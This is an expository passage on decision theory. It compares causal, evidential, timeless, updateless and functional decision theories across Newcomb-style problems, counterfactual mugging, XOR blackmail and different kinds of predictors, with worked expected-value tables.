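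If you submit a program that runs CDT, it will defect. Each TDT program then has an expected score of 2.5 if it cooperates, because it scores 5 against another TDT program and 0 against yours. Its expected score from defecting is only 1, since the other TDT programs would defect too. The TDT programs therefore cooperate, and your program scores 6. If you submit a TDT program instead, everyone cooperates and it scores 5. So even a TDT agent should submit the CDT program, and if she were playing in person, she would want to rewrite herself. Yudkowsky objected to CDT because it leads agents to regret their own decision procedure in this way.

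Yudkowsky replied that the game falls outside the problems that TDT was meant for. The other programs respond both to what yours will do and to whether its choice is tied to theirs, so they could treat two defecting programs differently. He had claimed only that TDT is stable where payoffs depend on the decision and not on how the agent reaches it, and the game does break that condition. But the game isn't an exotic trick like the Alphabetical Box, because the other programs are written only to score well against opponents whose code they have read, not to punish or reward a method.

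In another 2009 post, Yudkowsky stated the limit more exactly. TDT works when what others do depends only on your own choice in that case. Newcomb's problem meets this condition by stipulation, and a game between two identical reasoners meets it by symmetry. He did not know a general way to stop the regress that arises when each player's choice depends on how the other's choice depends on it. He also had no general rule for an agent who has seen a coin land against her and must decide whether to pay for a prize she could have won only if it had landed the other way.

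## Updateless decision theory and the choice of policies

Vladimir Nesov called the coin problem "counterfactual mugging". According to *Timeline of decision theory*, he introduced it in March 2009. A predictor that you know to be honest and reliable tells you it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, and the predictor asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000 if it had predicted you would pay the $100 on tails.

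In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. You will never meet the predictor again, you heard about the offer only after the toss, so you could not commit in advance, and you are asked not to count any parallel worlds in which the coin landed heads. If you pay, you only lose $100. Before the toss, however, being someone who would pay had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while being someone who would refuse had an expected value of zero.

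Under both CDT and EDT, you should keep the $100 once you know that the coin landed tails. Yudkowsky thought that the only reflectively consistent answer was to pay, because an agent who expected many such offers would rewrite herself to pay. He lacked a decision rule that gave this answer. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) provides one by having the agent decide as if she did not know how the coin had landed.

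### Comparing policies

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) models the agent as a program whose input is everything the agent remembers and observes, and whose output is a decision. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program at one or more points, perhaps once when a predictor simulates the agent and again when the agent chooses. The agent considers how the larger program would run if its own program returned each possible output on this input. It keeps the probabilities it started with, even for possibilities that conflict with its input, and ignores a possibility only if its output would make no difference there.

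That first version evaluated one output at a time, and Wei Dai published a correction in February 2010. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the fault with another coin toss. An agent sees how the coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but she receives the money only if she would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. Suppose she sees heads and thinks it 80% likely that she would have chosen $10 on tails. Choosing $10 is worth $8 on average and choosing $20 is worth $4, so she chooses $10. If she sees tails, the same reasoning leads her to choose $10, although she could have had $20 either way.

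The corrected theory avoids this by comparing whole policies:

1. List every policy, that is, every way of assigning an act to each observation you might make.
2. For each policy, work out how likely each possible history of the world would be if you followed it, using the probabilities you held before observing anything.
3. Find the policy with the highest expected utility.
4. Look at what you have actually observed, and do what that policy assigns to it.

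McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

where E is a possible history, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability that the agent gives to that history if she implements f. None of this depends on what she observes. Once she has found the best policy, she only has to look up the right act.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because a policy can assign different acts to different observations. Wei Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw the agent states the probability of red and receives a score for accuracy. Her best policy is to state the share of red among the remaining balls. If the first ball is red, she says 4/9 for the second, as an agent who updates would. Updating and following the best policy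 recommend different acts only when her response to one observation affects what happens to her in cases where she observes something else. In counterfactual mugging, for example, what she would do on tails affects what she receives on heads.

A TDT agent first updates on what she has seen and then asks which output of her computation would be best, rather than comparing policies. FDT is closer to UDT. The formula in *Functional Decision Theory* compares single acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that compares policies.

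### Agents who have already seen the result

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a traveller whom a driver leaves in the desert because he foresees that she won't pay him afterwards. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory*, Parfit's hitchhiker would owe the driver $1,000 when they reached the city, and dying in the desert would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The driver cannot enforce payment, but is very good at telling whether she will pay.

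Once she is in the city, a causal agent sees nothing to gain by paying. An evidential agent agrees, since she already knows that she is safe. Drivers therefore tend to leave both of them behind. UDT compares the two policies as they stood before anyone stopped for her. If the driver is right 90% of the time, the average losses are

- paying on arrival: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900
- refusing on arrival: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

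and she pays, although she can see that she is already in the city.

Yudkowsky claimed that TDT also pays the driver, even though it doesn't pay when the coin lands tails. This is probably because the ride depended on the driver's prediction, and so on the traveller's computation. If she supposes that her computation had a different output, she must also suppose that she is probably still in the desert. The coin didn't depend on her computation, so a TDT agent holds it fixed at tails, just as she holds her genes fixed in the gum problem. An updateless agent pays because she still counts what her policy would earn on heads, though she doesn't think her policy influences the coin either.

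The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In the version that *Functional Decision Theory* takes from Gary Drescher, the predictor puts the million in the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that both boxes are full. She might see a full box or an empty one, so she has four policies. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, they are worth:

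| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | Take both | $900,100 |
| Take only the large box | Take only the large box | $900,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $101,000 |
| Take both | Take only the large box | $100,100 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 when the million is visible and take it when the million is missing. CDT and EDT choose one act at a time after seeing the contents, so both take the $1,000 in either case, which is the policy in the third row.

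In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that taking both boxes is rational even when they are transparent, since it guarantees $1,000 more. He accepts that nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes are the same problem. In each, you first receive something worth $1,000,000 because a predictor expects you to give up $1,000 afterwards. They suspect that people who pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to the vivid sight of the money, or to the thought of betraying someone who saved their life.

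Their comparison shows that a theory should treat the two cases alike, but not how it should treat them. Most of us would pay the driver out of gratitude or because we had promised, and the problem removes these reasons by making the traveller selfish. A two-boxer can say that the traveller then has no reason to pay.

Another argument for updateless decision theory concerns information. An evidential agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in the large box, because once she sees it she will take both boxes, and a good predictor will have foreseen that. It is strange for a rational person to pay to avoid learning a relevant fact. An updateless agent doesn't need the blindfold, because she can adopt a policy that ignores what she sees. Looking therefore cannot hurt her, as long as the predictor responds to her choices and not to the fact that she looked.

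In counterfactual mugging, both standard theories would endorse paying if someone asked early enough. LessWrong explains how early, assuming that the predictor scans the agent at some point and later simulates her:

| | Before the scan | After the scan, before she learns the result | After she learns that the coin landed tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Commit to paying | Refuse | Refuse |
| EDT | Commit to paying | Commit to paying | Refuse |
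| UDT | Pay | Pay | Pay |

A causal agent stops favouring the commitment once committing can no longer influence the simulation. An evidential agent stops once she learns the result, because heads is then ruled out and paying cannot be a sign that she will receive anything. An updateless agent continues to favour the commitment after both of these points.

The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. If it is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who would refuse, paying is the better policy whenever its accuracy is above 50.5%.

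A causal agent might also reach this answer without taking an earlier standpoint. If the predictor simulates her whenever the coin lands heads, then when she hears the request she cannot tell whether she is the real person on tails or the simulation on heads. Suppose she considers these equally likely and cares about what the real person receives. Paying is then worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 by CDT's standards, which is $4,950 again. But this works only if the predictor uses a simulation that she could mistake herself for. If the predictor reasons about her more abstractly, she has no reason to doubt that she is the real person on tails, who would only lose $100 by paying.

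### XOR blackmail

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein call the problem with the termite letter "XOR blackmail". ("XOR" is a logician's term for "exactly one of these two".) The honest predictor writes only if the house is sound and the owner will pay $1,000, or if the house has termites and she won't pay. Termites cost her $1,000,000. Suppose that 10% of houses have them, and that 1,000 owners would pay on receiving the letter and another 1,000 would refuse:

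| | Owners who would pay | Owners who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 100, no letter | 100, letter |
| Sound houses | 900, letter, each pays $1,000 | 900, no letter |
| Average loss | $100,900 | $100,000 |

For an owner who would pay, the letter is wonderful news, and for one who would refuse it is terrible news. But termites infest 100 houses in each group. If q is the probability of termites, the average losses are

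- policy of paying: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000
- policy of refusing: q × $1,000,000

Paying costs an extra (1 − q) × $1,000 and prevents no damage, so UDT recommends refusing for any q below 1.

An evidential agent who already has the letter pays, because paying would show that the house is sound. Given the chance before any letter arrived, she would have committed to refusing, because at that stage her policy would have given her no evidence about termites. As in Newcomb's Soda, she would pay to prevent a choice that she expects to make.

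CDT also recommends refusing, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking each kind of agent, after she has refused and found termites, what would have happened if she had paid. The causal agent says the letter would still have come and she would have lost another $1,000, which means that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. An FDT agent says she would have had the termites but no letter.

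If an agent concluded from Newcomb's problem that she should always do what successful people do, she would pay after receiving the letter, because everyone who does so has a sound house.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with a blackmailer who can choose whether to cause the harm. Her program will publish a secret, costing her and the victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Causal and evidential agents pay once the program is running, so she targets them. The best policy against a perfect predictor is to refuse, because then she never starts the program.

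However, this result depends on the blackmailer's accuracy. Suppose the blackmailer is wrong about 10% of the people who would refuse and 10% of those who would pay. Refusers then lose $100,000 on average and payers only $900, so UDT recommends paying. Refusing is the better policy only if the error rate is below about 0.1%. In XOR blackmail, refusing is the better policy whatever the chance of termites, because it never makes the damage more likely.

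### Policies about gum

In the basic gum problem, the agent observes nothing relevant before she chooses. She has only two policies, chewing and abstaining, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. An earlier standpoint makes no difference either, because she still has a 50% chance of carrying the gene. Everything depends on M(f, E), the probability that she gives to each history if she follows a policy:

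- If her policy is no evidence about the gene, her risk of death is 48.5% if she chews and 55% if she abstains, and UDT recommends chewing.
- If her policy is as good a sign of the gene as other people's acts are, her risk is 80.9% if she chews and 19.8% if she abstains, and UDT recommends abstaining.

A supporter of UDT can't assume the first of these without argument. According to LessWrong, UDT treats consequences as EDT does, by conditioning on the agent's policy rather than cutting the arrows that lead into it. Wei Dai left this part of the theory to a "mathematical intuition", which he described as a placeholder for an unsolved problem.

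Giving the agent something to observe leaves the difficulty in place. Suppose again that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers crave gum. If half of the people who follow each policy carry the gene, the death rates are:

| If she craves gum | If she does not | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Chew | Chew | 48.5% |
| Chew | Abstain | 50.4% |
| Abstain | Chew | 53.2% |
| Abstain | Abstain | 55.0% |

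Chewing is best whether or not the agent has a craving, and we could have found this by considering each observation separately. What she would do with a craving doesn't affect her risk without one, because no predictor links the two cases. But if 54% of people who would always chew were carriers, and only 46% of those who would always abstain, the top row would rise to 51.7% and the bottom row would fall to 51.5%. An agent who counted that difference as evidence would prefer always abstaining to always chewing.

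As with the tickle defense, she can dismiss that evidence if the gene affects only cravings, but perhaps not if it affects how people reason. An agent who adopts an earlier standpoint still reasons now, with a brain that the gene has already affected.

UDT can therefore recommend taking one box and chewing gum, but comparing policies isn't enough to get both answers. The agent also has to treat her policy as connected with the prediction but not with the gene. TDT represents this judgement explicitly, with an arrow from her computation to the prediction and none to the gene. In UDT, the judgement is part of M.

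### Why an earlier standpoint should count

A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* asked why an agent should use old probabilities when she has better ones. The agent knows that the coin landed tails, and the $4,950 was the expected value of a gamble she has lost.

Another reader answered by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Suppose the predictor tells you that you would have received $10,000, but it found you would have refused to pay on tails. You would certainly wish you were someone who pays, and you can't be that person unless you pay when the coin lands tails. The last claim is true, but the wish belongs to a person who saw heads. The person who saw tails can agree that she would have had that wish and still ask why she should act on it.

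A third reader offered a more familiar case. While you are out, a lottery van comes to your street with two tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own money, and it loses. Most people would probably repay him, because buying the ticket was a good decision on your behalf. But other readers pointed out that you have a continuing friendship with Bob, and that he bought the ticket without first predicting whether you would repay him. The example mostly supports being fair to Bob because he spent money on you, which the predictor in Nesov's problem has not done.

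Updateless agents also can't defend this choice by pointing to their bank balances, as one-boxers can. Among the people the coin-tossing predictor asks for $100, those who pay end up $100 worse off than those who refuse. The payers do better on average only if we also count the people who saw heads, and the dispute is about whether to count them.

In the philosopher William MacAskill's Bomb case, you must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand one costs you $100. The left-hand one is free, but you can see that it contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right-hand box if you saw a bomb. If it had expected you to take the left-hand one anyway, it would have left that box empty. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person alive, so nobody can learn from your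 example.

A policy of taking the right-hand box on seeing a bomb costs $100 almost every time, while a policy of taking the left-hand box is free but kills you in the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor was wrong. By the probabilities you had before seeing the bomb, the second policy is better unless you value your life at more than about $100 trillion trillion. Under UDT, you should therefore take the box with the bomb.

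Defenders reply that hardly anyone with this policy will ever see the bomb. That is correct and explains why the policy looked good in advance, but it doesn't give the person looking at the bomb a reason to follow the policy. Unlike the hitchhiker, she has gained nothing from her disposition except a very good chance of saving $100. Bomb is the strongest case against the view that it is always rational to carry out the best policy, because it lacks anything that might otherwise excuse the act.

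A recent proposal treats theories like updateless decision theory as theories of commitment. On this view, an agent had good reason to commit in advance to taking the left-hand box, but taking it is not rational by her own standards when she chooses. Whether anyone could make herself keep such a commitment is then a psychological question.

### How far back the standpoint lies

Even someone who accepts an earlier standpoint has to say which one, because an agent who doesn't know the coin's result will pay and one who does will refuse. Supporters of UDT might seem to have picked the moment that gives the answer they want.

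She can reply that the theory itself settles much of this. Suppose the predictor uses a weighted coin and tells the agent its weighting before asking for the $100. Paying is the better policy only if the chance of heads was above about 1%. An updateless agent who hears that it was 0.5% will refuse, even if she had previously thought that most coins were fair, because her response to that figure matters only in cases where the coin has that weighting. She acts on the weighting but not on the result of the toss, and she doesn't need a separate rule for which information to act on.

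Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* found a harder case in a rival predictor, No-mega. It gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the original predictor. Let p be the chance of meeting No-mega instead of the original. Then

- being someone who pays is worth (1 − p) × $4,950
- being someone who refuses is worth p × $10,000

Paying is the better policy if p is below about 33%. The agent may object that No-mega no longer matters, because she has now met the original predictor. A critic will reply that, by the same reasoning, she may ignore heads because she has seen the coin. A consistent updateless agent has to count both possibilities. One reader thought that this would rarely change anything, because a predictor that rewards refusing is no more likely than one that rewards paying, so the two cancel out. That may be so, but it is a claim about what the agent's prior probabilities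 should be, which UDT takes as given.

Those probabilities have a natural source if the agent is a program. A comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests that the program should respond to each input with whatever its creator would have entered in an enormous table of ideal responses. Someone else nicknamed this "pass the buck" decision theory. A person has no such creator, and there is no moment when her table would have been filled in. She had no opinions about coins or predictors as a newborn, and if we choose a later date, we have to decide which parts of her knowledge at that date she may use. Two people who know the same facts today could also be required to act differently because their pasts differ.

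Choosing among policies is also difficult in practice, because their number grows very quickly. With two acts and one yes-or-no observation, there are four policies. With ten such observations, there are 1,024 possible inputs, and the number of policies has more than 300 digits. Work from 2024 looks for problems in which an agent can value one act at a time and still do well overall. This is easiest when the effect of changing one act doesn't depend on what she would do in other situations. Counterfactual mugging meets that condition, since only her response to tails matters. The choice between $10 and $20 doesn't meet it, because what she gains by choosing $20 on heads depends on what she would choose on tails.

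The remaining difficulty is uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose the predictor uses the millionth digit of π instead of a coin, with an odd digit in place of tails. Before calculating the digit, an agent might give odd and even a probability of 50% each. Afterwards she knows that the digit is odd and could never have been even. If she treats the digit like the coin, she should pay $100 for the sake of a case that was always impossible. If she doesn't, then before the calculation she will regret that she is going to refuse, and UDT was supposed to remove that inconsistency.

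An agent who follows UDT can't reason from a standpoint with no mathematics, because she needs mathematics to work out what each policy is worth. So she has to be updateless about some of what she has worked out and rely on the rest, and UDT has no rule for deciding which is which. According to LessWrong, a full statement of UDT would need a sound theory of uncertainty about logic and mathematics, which nobody has yet produced.

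## Perfect, fallible and trait-reading predictors

Most of the calculations so far assume a predictor that is right about 90% of people and leave its method largely unspecified. The method matters at least as much as the accuracy, because a commitment to take only the opaque box is worth $799,000 with one 90% predictor and loses $1,000 with another.

### What accuracy is worth

Let p be the predictor's accuracy. Suppose that it is equally good at predicting people who take one box and people who take both, and that it does no worse with people who have already committed themselves. Committing to one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and committing to both is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. So committing to one box gains

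(2p − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

In Newcomb's Soda, by comparison, people drink a soda and then choose an ice cream, and p is the share whose ice cream matches their soda.

| p | Gain from committing to one box | Gain from committing to vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
| 50.05% | $0 | $1,000 |
| 60% | $199,000 | $1,000 |
| 90% | $799,000 | $1,000 |
| 100% | $999,000 | $1,000 |

Each percentage point of accuracy adds $20,000 to the gain from taking one box. The break-even point depends on the prizes; Neal notes that it would be 55% if the opaque box could hold only ten times as much as the transparent one. The gain from choosing vanilla stays the same, because the soda does not affect a choice that people made before they drank it.

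Nozick thought that opinions would differ only if the predictor was almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if it was right 60% of the time. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would still take only one. An evidential agent should, since she expects $600,000 from taking one box and $401,000 from taking both. Nozick may have been picturing a different kind of predictor, because 60% accuracy sounds like a person making a rough guess from a few facts about you, and it is odd to give up $1,000 because of a guess like that.

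A single accuracy figure can also be misleading. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor that expects everyone to take both will be right 99% of the time without examining anybody, but it will be wrong about every one-boxer. The gain from committing to one box is (a + b − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, where a is the predictor's accuracy about one-boxers and b is its accuracy about two-boxers. Here a = 0 and b = 1, so committing to one box loses $1,000.

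### Whether infallibility matters

When p is 100%, an agent cannot take one box and find it empty ($0) or take both and find the million ($1,001,000). The dominance argument compares the two choices with the box full and again with it empty, but only one choice is now possible in each case. It therefore seems that dominance no longer applies and that the agent is just choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

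Causal theorists reply that an outcome that never occurs can still be what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. You can be certain that you will never put your hand on a hot stove, and it is still true that the stove would burn you if you did. Similarly, a two-boxer who is sure that the opaque box is empty can say that she would have got nothing by taking only that box, even though no player ever ends up with nothing.

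Whether the reply works depends on what "infallible" means. Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, uses it for a predictor that is certainly right about the choice you *actually* make, which leaves open whether it would have been right had you made the other. We could stipulate that it would have been right either way. Then the box would be full if you took only that box, and CDT's own formula recommends doing so. But this stipulation drops the assumption the two-boxer relied on, that the contents do not depend on your choice. A perfect record, however long, is evidence only of the weaker kind of infallibility, which concerns actual choices.

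Philosophers have written about the perfect predictor as a topic of its own since at least *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (Hubin and Ross, 1985). Ahmed argues that it is irrational to take both boxes from a very good predictor but only one from a perfect one. He attributes the temptation to do so to the certainty effect, a well-documented cognitive illusion in which people give special weight to the last small step from almost certain to certain. He also discusses this effect in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The effect also occurs in the Allais paradox.

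Under the formula above, committing to one box gains $998,998 with a predictor that makes one mistake in a million and $999,000 with a perfect one. An evidential agent compares the same amounts when she chooses, and the $2 difference is a strange reason for her to change her mind. The predictor's accuracy makes no difference to a causal agent's comparison. So neither theory supports a person who switches to one box only when the predictor is perfect, but this doesn't settle which of her two answers she should give up. Ahmed, who defends EDT, would have her take one box in both cases, and a causal theorist can use the same argument to have her take both boxes in both cases.

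A perfect record might also reasonably change her mind by making her doubt what she has been told. After a thousand correct predictions in a row, she may suspect that her choice affects the box after all, perhaps through cheating. If c is the chance that it does, CDT values one-boxing at c × $1,000,000 against the certain $1,000, so she should one-box under CDT if c is more than 0.1%. The predictor's accuracy matters here only as evidence about whether her choice affects the box.

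Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, thinks that nobody is entitled to rewrite the story in this way. On his view, the link between choice and contents is science fiction, and it is a mistake to look for a plausible mechanism behind it. The predictor only reflects the agent's own decision back at her, so she is playing a sort of Prisoner's Dilemma against herself, and there is no right choice. This may fairly describe the problem as people usually tell it, but it can't help someone who faces a predictor that works in some definite way, and she is the person who needs to know whether a commitment would do any good.

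Determinism causes more trouble for the causal reply than perfect accuracy does. Suppose the predictor works out a two-boxer's choice from the state of the world last week and deterministic laws that she believes. To suppose that she chooses otherwise, she has to imagine either that last week was different or that the laws fail. She needs to keep last week as it was, including the prediction, so she imagines that the laws fail. Now someone offers her a bet that those laws are true. She believes them, so she should accept. But if she expects to decline, she has to suppose that accepting would involve a failure of the laws, in which case she would lose. To get the bet right, she must keep the laws and let last week vary, and then the prediction varies too. Fusco sets out this challenge from Adam Elga, who argues that no single way of supposing an act gives both the sensible bet and two-boxing.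 The challenge applies only if the payoffs depend on the laws themselves, so predictors that merely judge character need not trouble a causal theorist.

### Choosing by coin or dice

Neal finds Nozick's stipulation that random choosers get an empty box unmotivated, and compares it to a rule that penalises people for using logarithms while they deliberate. But one of Neal's own examples shows that the stipulation has a purpose. Half of the participants use a device that gives them an 80% chance of taking one box, and the other half use one that gives them a 20% chance. A predictor that can tell the groups apart, but can't foresee what the devices will select, fills the box for everyone in the 80% group and for nobody else. It will be right 80% of the time. But anyone in the 80% group can work out that her box is full whatever her device selects. Her choice is therefore not evidence about what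 is in the box, so she should take both boxes according to EDT as well as CDT.

Neal shows that if a predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations of a person, that person may also do best by choosing at random. Suppose, in a simplified case, that the predictor runs 100 simulations, each randomising independently, and puts the million in the box if most of them take one box. Someone who takes one box with probability three-quarters is almost certain to find the million, and a quarter of the time she gets another $1,000 with it. On average she gets about $250 more than someone who always takes one box. Nozick's stipulation rules this strategy out, because the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects her to randomise.

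Scott Aaronson's alternative, which Neal describes, is to have the predictor randomise too. If you take one box with probability x, the predictor fills the box with probability x. Your average winnings are then x × $1,000,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000. EDT recommends making x as large as possible, while CDT treats the contents as settled and recommends making x zero, so the two theories disagree as before. However, this predictor is right only half of the time about someone who tosses a fair coin.

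Leslie (1991) instead uses random choices to rule out explanations based on traits. The narrator of his version has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. If the contents still matched his choices, no inborn trait or settled character could explain the match. The correlation between the gum gene and chewing would quickly break down if people chose this way.

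### Four ways to predict

Neal calculates how accurate a predictor could be if it knew only which group each person belonged to. In one of his examples, 80% of people are in a group where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a group where 55% do. The predictor predicts that everyone in the smaller group, and a random 13.9% of the larger group, will take one box. It is correct for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

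For a person who knows only the 77% figure, one-boxing has the higher expected value under EDT, by $539,000. But a commitment to one box, however early or sincere, would lose $1,000, because it wouldn't move anyone from one group to the other. The formula for the value of a commitment doesn't apply here, because it requires the predictor to be just as accurate about people who have committed themselves.

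Predictors range from those that follow your reasoning in full to those that ignore it. The table shows what each theory recommends at the time of choice. The FDT entries also apply to TDT, except where the agent can already tell what is in the box.

| What the predictor does | Would a commitment alter the prediction? | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates you | Yes, if made before the simulation | One box | Both, unless you may be the simulation | One box |
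| Reads your published views | Only if it changes what you publish | Both, if you know what it read | Both | One box, if the same reasoning produced them |
| Uses your nationality | No | Both, if you know what it expects of your compatriots | Both | Both, unless enough compatriots reason as you do |
| Reads a gene | No | One box, unless you can detect the gene's influence | Both | Both |

**Simulation.** Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of human beings would require simulating their thoughts, and that CDT then recommends one box. If the simulation is conscious, a causal agent may herself be the simulation, which is also the reason she could pay in counterfactual mugging. If she thinks it as likely as not that she is the simulation, and cares about what the real participant receives, one-boxing is better by $499,500 in expectation on causal grounds alone. FDT recommends one box whether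 or not she could be the simulation.

An agent might hope to satisfy such a predictor by making a commitment and later abandoning it. Slezak accuses Burgess of relying on a gap between the brain state that the predictor scans and the decision itself. He compares this to the story of the servant who flees to Samarra to avoid Death, who was already planning to meet him there. Slezak is right that a reliable predictor would take a possible change of heart into account. If the predictor can foresee the agent's final decision, a commitment changes the prediction only by changing what she will actually do.

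**Published views.** A predictor that relies on what people have published is much easier to fool, because an insincere article in favour of one-boxing works as well as a sincere one. A silent commitment has no effect on the prediction. CDT therefore recommends publishing the article before the prediction is made and then taking both boxes. EDT also recommends taking both boxes once the agent knows what she published and knows that the predictor used nothing else, because her choice then gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box.

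*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) reaches a related result about an agent called Alice and a predictor who has all of her data and possibly more. Her best choice depends heavily on how strongly she believes that the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions. If she doesn't believe this at all, taking both boxes is the only optimal choice. The defenders of EDT who appeal to self-knowledge make a similar claim. It explains why a predictor that reads your essays differs from one that reads your brain, even if both have been equally accurate in the past, since you already know what is in your essays.

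FDT's recommendation depends on how the author came to write the essays. If she reached her published view by the same reasoning she is using now, then supposing that this reasoning had a different output means supposing that the essays were different too, and FDT recommends taking one box. If she wrote them years ago to please a supervisor, they may have no such connection to her present reasoning.

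**Nationality.** MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, suggests that Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, so a predictor could beat chance by knowing only your nationality. A Scot who knows about this tendency, and knows that the predictor uses only nationality, can infer that her box is probably full. Her own choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so EDT recommends taking both. If she has no idea how other Scots choose, her own choice is some evidence of how they do, and EDT may recommend taking one. Neal makes the same point about the philosophy student whom Cassandra asked only about her studies. If the student knows her fellow students' opinions, she can work out that her box is empty. A newcomer to the department might not know their opinions, and might take her own inclination as evidence of theirs unless she thinks she is unusual.

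A predictor that reads genes differs from the predictor of the Scots mainly because people usually know their nationality but may not know their genes. EDT can therefore recommend taking one box in more cases. FDT gives no reason to take one box, because only the act itself depends on the agent's reasoning. As Topper says, FDT behaves just like CDT in that situation.

### MacAskill's objection

MacAskill thinks that most realistic predictors resemble the one that knows only your nationality. A predictor could also go by your past behaviour, or paint the transparent box your favourite colour to make it hard for you to leave behind. None of these methods involves running your algorithm or anything like it. He argues that FDT should therefore treat the connection as a mere statistical correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although its supporters were trying to justify taking one.

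Some defenders of FDT answer that the connection may go deeper than it looks, since there must be some reason why Scots choose as they do. Suppose that a tenth of them learned a way of thinking from the same childhood fairy tale, and that the predictor fills a Scot's box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who take one box. On FDT, a Scot who thinks this way should suppose that if she changed her mind, the rest of that tenth would too. That would change the chance of a full box by ten percentage points, which is worth $100,000. Even if only one Scot in a thousand reasoned as she did, the effect would balance the $1,000 she gives up by taking one box. So FDT doesn't clearly recommend taking both boxes here, though it's also unclear how anyone could estimate how many Scots reason alike.

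MacAskill also complains that FDT's advice changes abruptly between cases that hardly differ. He imagines a physical process S, similar to the lesion in the smoking problem, which gives people a tendency to take one box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. Nobody is predicting anything, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Then he adds an agent who looks at S and puts the money in if S is going to make you a one-boxer. He presumes that a supporter of FDT will now want to take one box, because there is a predictor. It seems arbitrary for the advice to depend on whether the causal chain passes through an agent.

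A supporter of FDT can refuse to switch. The agent who looks at S is reading a trait that doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning about boxes, so taking both is right whether or not the agent is there. MacAskill reports that Demski suggested a similar reply to him, that FDT could accept two-boxing in cases like that of the Scots. MacAskill answers that FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation. That is probably true of many one-boxers, and EDT may suit them better. It is less true of Yudkowsky, because his argument began with what an early commitment could achieve, and a commitment achieves nothing against S, no matter who looks at it.

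The objection is harder to answer when S changes gradually. MacAskill imagines a sequence of cases in which S becomes steadily more complicated and more like an agent making predictions. At some point, FDT's advice must switch from taking both boxes to taking one, and he finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change in S could cause this switch.

But every theory that picks the better of two acts will switch its advice at some point. For example, CDT switches from two-boxing to one-boxing when the chance that the predictor waits to see your choice rises past 0.1%. Nobody counts this against CDT, because the two choices are worth the same at that point, and a small mistake about the chance costs very little. FDT could switch just as harmlessly. Let d be the amount by which the chance of a full box would change if your reasoning had a different output. One-boxing gains d × $1,000,000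 − $1,000 over two-boxing, so if d grows smoothly along the sequence, the advice changes when d passes 0.1%, where the two choices are worth almost the same.

This is a good answer if dependence comes in degrees. But if a predictor either runs your algorithm or doesn't, d could jump from zero to nearly one between two neighbouring cases, and the value of one-boxing would jump by nearly a million dollars. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein explain dependence in terms of several implementations of one mathematical function. If we suppose that the function has a different result, all its implementations have that result too, which suggests that dependence is all or nothing. *Functional Decision Theory* allows a weaker dependence when the model of the agent is imperfect, as the answer requires, but gives no rule for measuring it.

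MacAskill doubts that there is any fact to measure about whether a predictor runs your algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. It computes the negative of each answer if the sign means what it means here, but does the same sums as ours if people there use the sign the other way round. Nothing in the machine determines which of these it is doing, he says, so there is no fact about whether it runs the same algorithm as ours.

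Demski replied that FDT was partly meant as an umbrella term for several theories and was vague by design. He added that EDT has its own serious problems with agents that are computer programs and can prove too much about their own actions. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) also accepts that FDT may be underdefined, and argues that more precise variants can achieve what FDT attempted. These are reasonable defences of unfinished work, but they don't show what someone should do about a predictor halfway along MacAskill's sequence.

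We could get part of the answer without a theory of algorithms by applying the earlier test to any predictor in the sequence. In that test, a coin decides people's commitments before the predictor examines them. The difference in how often the two groups find the million measures how strongly the prediction responds to a commitment. A causal theorist can accept all of this as advice about commitments. But FDT also requires a value of d for people who made no commitment and for predictors that finished predicting long ago, and this experiment can't supply it.

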